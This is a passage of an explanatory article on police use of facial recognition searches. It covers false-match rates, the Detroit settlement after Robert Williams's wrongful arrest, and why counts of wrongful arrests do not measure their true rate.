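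The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the Florida database, calls such failures "a people problem" and says search results are never matches. The people did fail, but their failures are more likely to matter because the database is so large. It holds about 40 million photographs, and 221 agencies can use it. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search would return about 40 photographs of strangers.

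Police also point to benefits. HMICFRS says officers can get results in seconds and less often need to publish a suspect's picture in the media, which protects people who look like him from public suspicion. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about 14 days without face searches and typically minutes with them. It also describes how police used images from CCTV, including a bus's cameras, to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours after he followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. A later version adds the case of a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him.

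The Home Office chose these cases because they went well, so they don't show how often searches succeed. HMICFRS found that forces generally could not clearly show that searches had improved their performance. Between April 2024 and March 2025, London's Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 suspects from images, 2,126 of them through facial recognition. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's super-recogniser unit, obtained these figures and asks why the money goes to technology when people made the other 80 per cent of identifications. The answer depends on how many of the 2,126 suspects staff would have identified without the technology, and at what cost, which the figures don't show.

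The speed of a search also weakens the excuse that investigators had no time to check a match. If a search saves close to 14 days, an investigator can use one of them to find out where the candidate was at the time of the crime.

### Detroit's rules after Robert Williams

Detroit has gone further than telling officers to corroborate a match. In June 2024 the city settled a lawsuit brought by Robert Williams, whose expired licence photograph had led police to arrest him for a shop theft. His case also involved a photo line-up, in which he was picked out by a security contractor who had watched the shop's footage but had never seen the thief in person.

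Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before putting a candidate in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers, to review cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant, and to pay Williams $300,000.

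The line-up rule is the most useful part because it stops officers from treating a witness's impression of the face as corroboration of the software's match. The ACLU wants similar rules in Maryland. Its *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists a ban on arrests based only on a search followed by human identification, and a ban on relying on searches by outside organisations. The second ban would have kept the CrimeDex tip out of Williams's case, but police would also lose some good leads. A milder rule could allow such a tip only if the sender disclosed the search and the police repeated it.

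Detroit police have since used face searches much less, with only nine in 2025. The new rules may have discouraged only searches that would have produced poor leads, or useful ones as well. Nine searches are too few to show which. Even if one search in 20 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be a 63 per cent chance of seeing none in nine.

### What a count of wrongful arrests can show

The ACLU has identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police have arrested since 2019 because of a false match from a face search, according to Reason. The individual cases show which checks were missing, but the count doesn't measure how likely a search is to lead to a wrongful arrest.

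Calculating the rate of wrongful arrests per search requires the number of searches. If American police had run 100,000 searches in that period, 15 wrongful arrests would be one in about 6,700. If they had run a million, it would be one in about 67,000. Fifteen is also a minimum, because police often don't disclose a search. If only one wrongful arrest in ten is known, both rates would be ten times as high.

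An investigator with a lead would also want to know what share of leads end in wrongful arrest. If one of Police Scotland's 57 leads in 2023–24 had ended in a wrongful arrest, that would have been 0.03 per cent of searches but 1.8 per cent of leads. To compare demographic groups, a force would have to record searches, leads, arrests and outcomes for each group.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Choudhury, Richardson, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and the woman from Tennessee all lived at least 100 miles from the crime, so they had a good chance of proving the police wrong. An innocent man who resembles the thief, lives two streets from the shop and spent the afternoon alone at home has no time card to prove where he was. If he also has an old theft conviction, he may plead guilty or lose at trial, and his arrest will not be counted as wrongful.
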